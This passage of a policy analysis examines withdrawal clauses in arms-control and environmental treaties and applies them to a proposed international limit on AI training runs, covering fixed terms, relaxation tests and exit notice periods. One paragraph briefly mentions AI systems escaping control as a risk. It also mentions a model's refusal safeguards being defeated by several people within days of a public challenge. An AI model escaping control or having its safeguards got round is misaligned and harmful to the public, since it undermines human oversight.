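| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 months | North Korea, though some members dispute that its exit was valid |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 3 months | None |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 6 months | United States, in 2002, which ended the treaty |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 12 months, longer if the member is at war | None |
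| Washington Naval Treaty | 2 years, with no exit before the end of 1936 | Japan, which ended the treaty for all |
| Paris Agreement on climate change | 1 year, after 3 years in force | United States, twice |
| Montreal Protocol | 1 year, after 4 years of membership | None |

Longer notice doesn't clearly keep members in. Nearly 190 countries have stayed in the Biological Weapons Convention, which they could leave in three months, while the United States has twice left the Paris Agreement, which requires longer notice. Omitting a withdrawal clause wouldn't stop a determined state from leaving either. Under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, a state can sometimes leave a treaty because circumstances have changed fundamentally, and Finke thinks an outsider catching up in AI might count as such a change.

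Finke recommends an agreement that lasts five years. During that time a new organisation would propose *relaxation conditions*, the tests that AI developers must pass before the limit rises. The conditions would have to address AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the parties hadn't agreed on them after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

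Each possible test has weaknesses. A council of experts could judge whether the risk had fallen, but governments might reject its verdict. The parties could wait for a period without serious AI incidents, though a state that wanted the limit to continue might cause one. They could also require a model that resists attempts to make it produce harmful output. Finke describes a system that held out fairly well through 3,000 hours of testing, but several people defeated it within five days of a public challenge.

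The fixed term would give smaller members a chance to bargain, which the NPT's members gave up in 1995, but it would help them only if they could win concessions from the leading AI powers. If an extension needs everyone's consent, a country that wants the limit to continue gains nothing by refusing, because refusal ends the limit. The United States, or any other member that wanted to resume training, could wait for the limit to expire. Finke also suggests letting a subset of members decide, which would reduce the number of vetoes and probably leave the choice to those same powers.

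Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances, which is shorter than most, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements that researchers had examined. A member that already had a large enough cluster could finish a 100-day run about seven months after giving notice, which would leave the others little time to respond. MIRI's draft requires twelve months' notice and makes the departing state first help to neutralise its large clusters and other dangerous assets, but a government angry enough to leave might not cooperate.

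### What one departure would change

The damage from an exit would depend on which state left and on its part in each stage.

| State that leaves | Decision stage | Scope stage | Implementation stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A country without large clusters | One vote fewer; some loss of legitimacy | Formal scope shrinks; effective scope stays the same for now | Inspections continue; its government may lose access to reports |
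| A chip producer such as South Korea | Members lose a partner in setting export rules | Its own training may matter little, but outsiders can obtain more chips | Inspectors lose factory records and can't trust the chip register |
| A host such as Malaysia | One vote fewer | Its clusters become available for forbidden runs | Inspectors lose access to those sites |
| The United States or China | A veto disappears, if it had one | The other would probably stop observing the limit too | Certificates lose the check that a rival provided |

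The case in the first row is harmless only while departures are rare. If sixty countries without large clusters left together, as Pretorius and Sauer suggest non-nuclear states could do under the NPT, inspectors would still see the same data centres. But the remaining members would find it harder to present chip export bans as enforcing a global norm, and companies looking for somewhere to build would have sixty more governments to approach.
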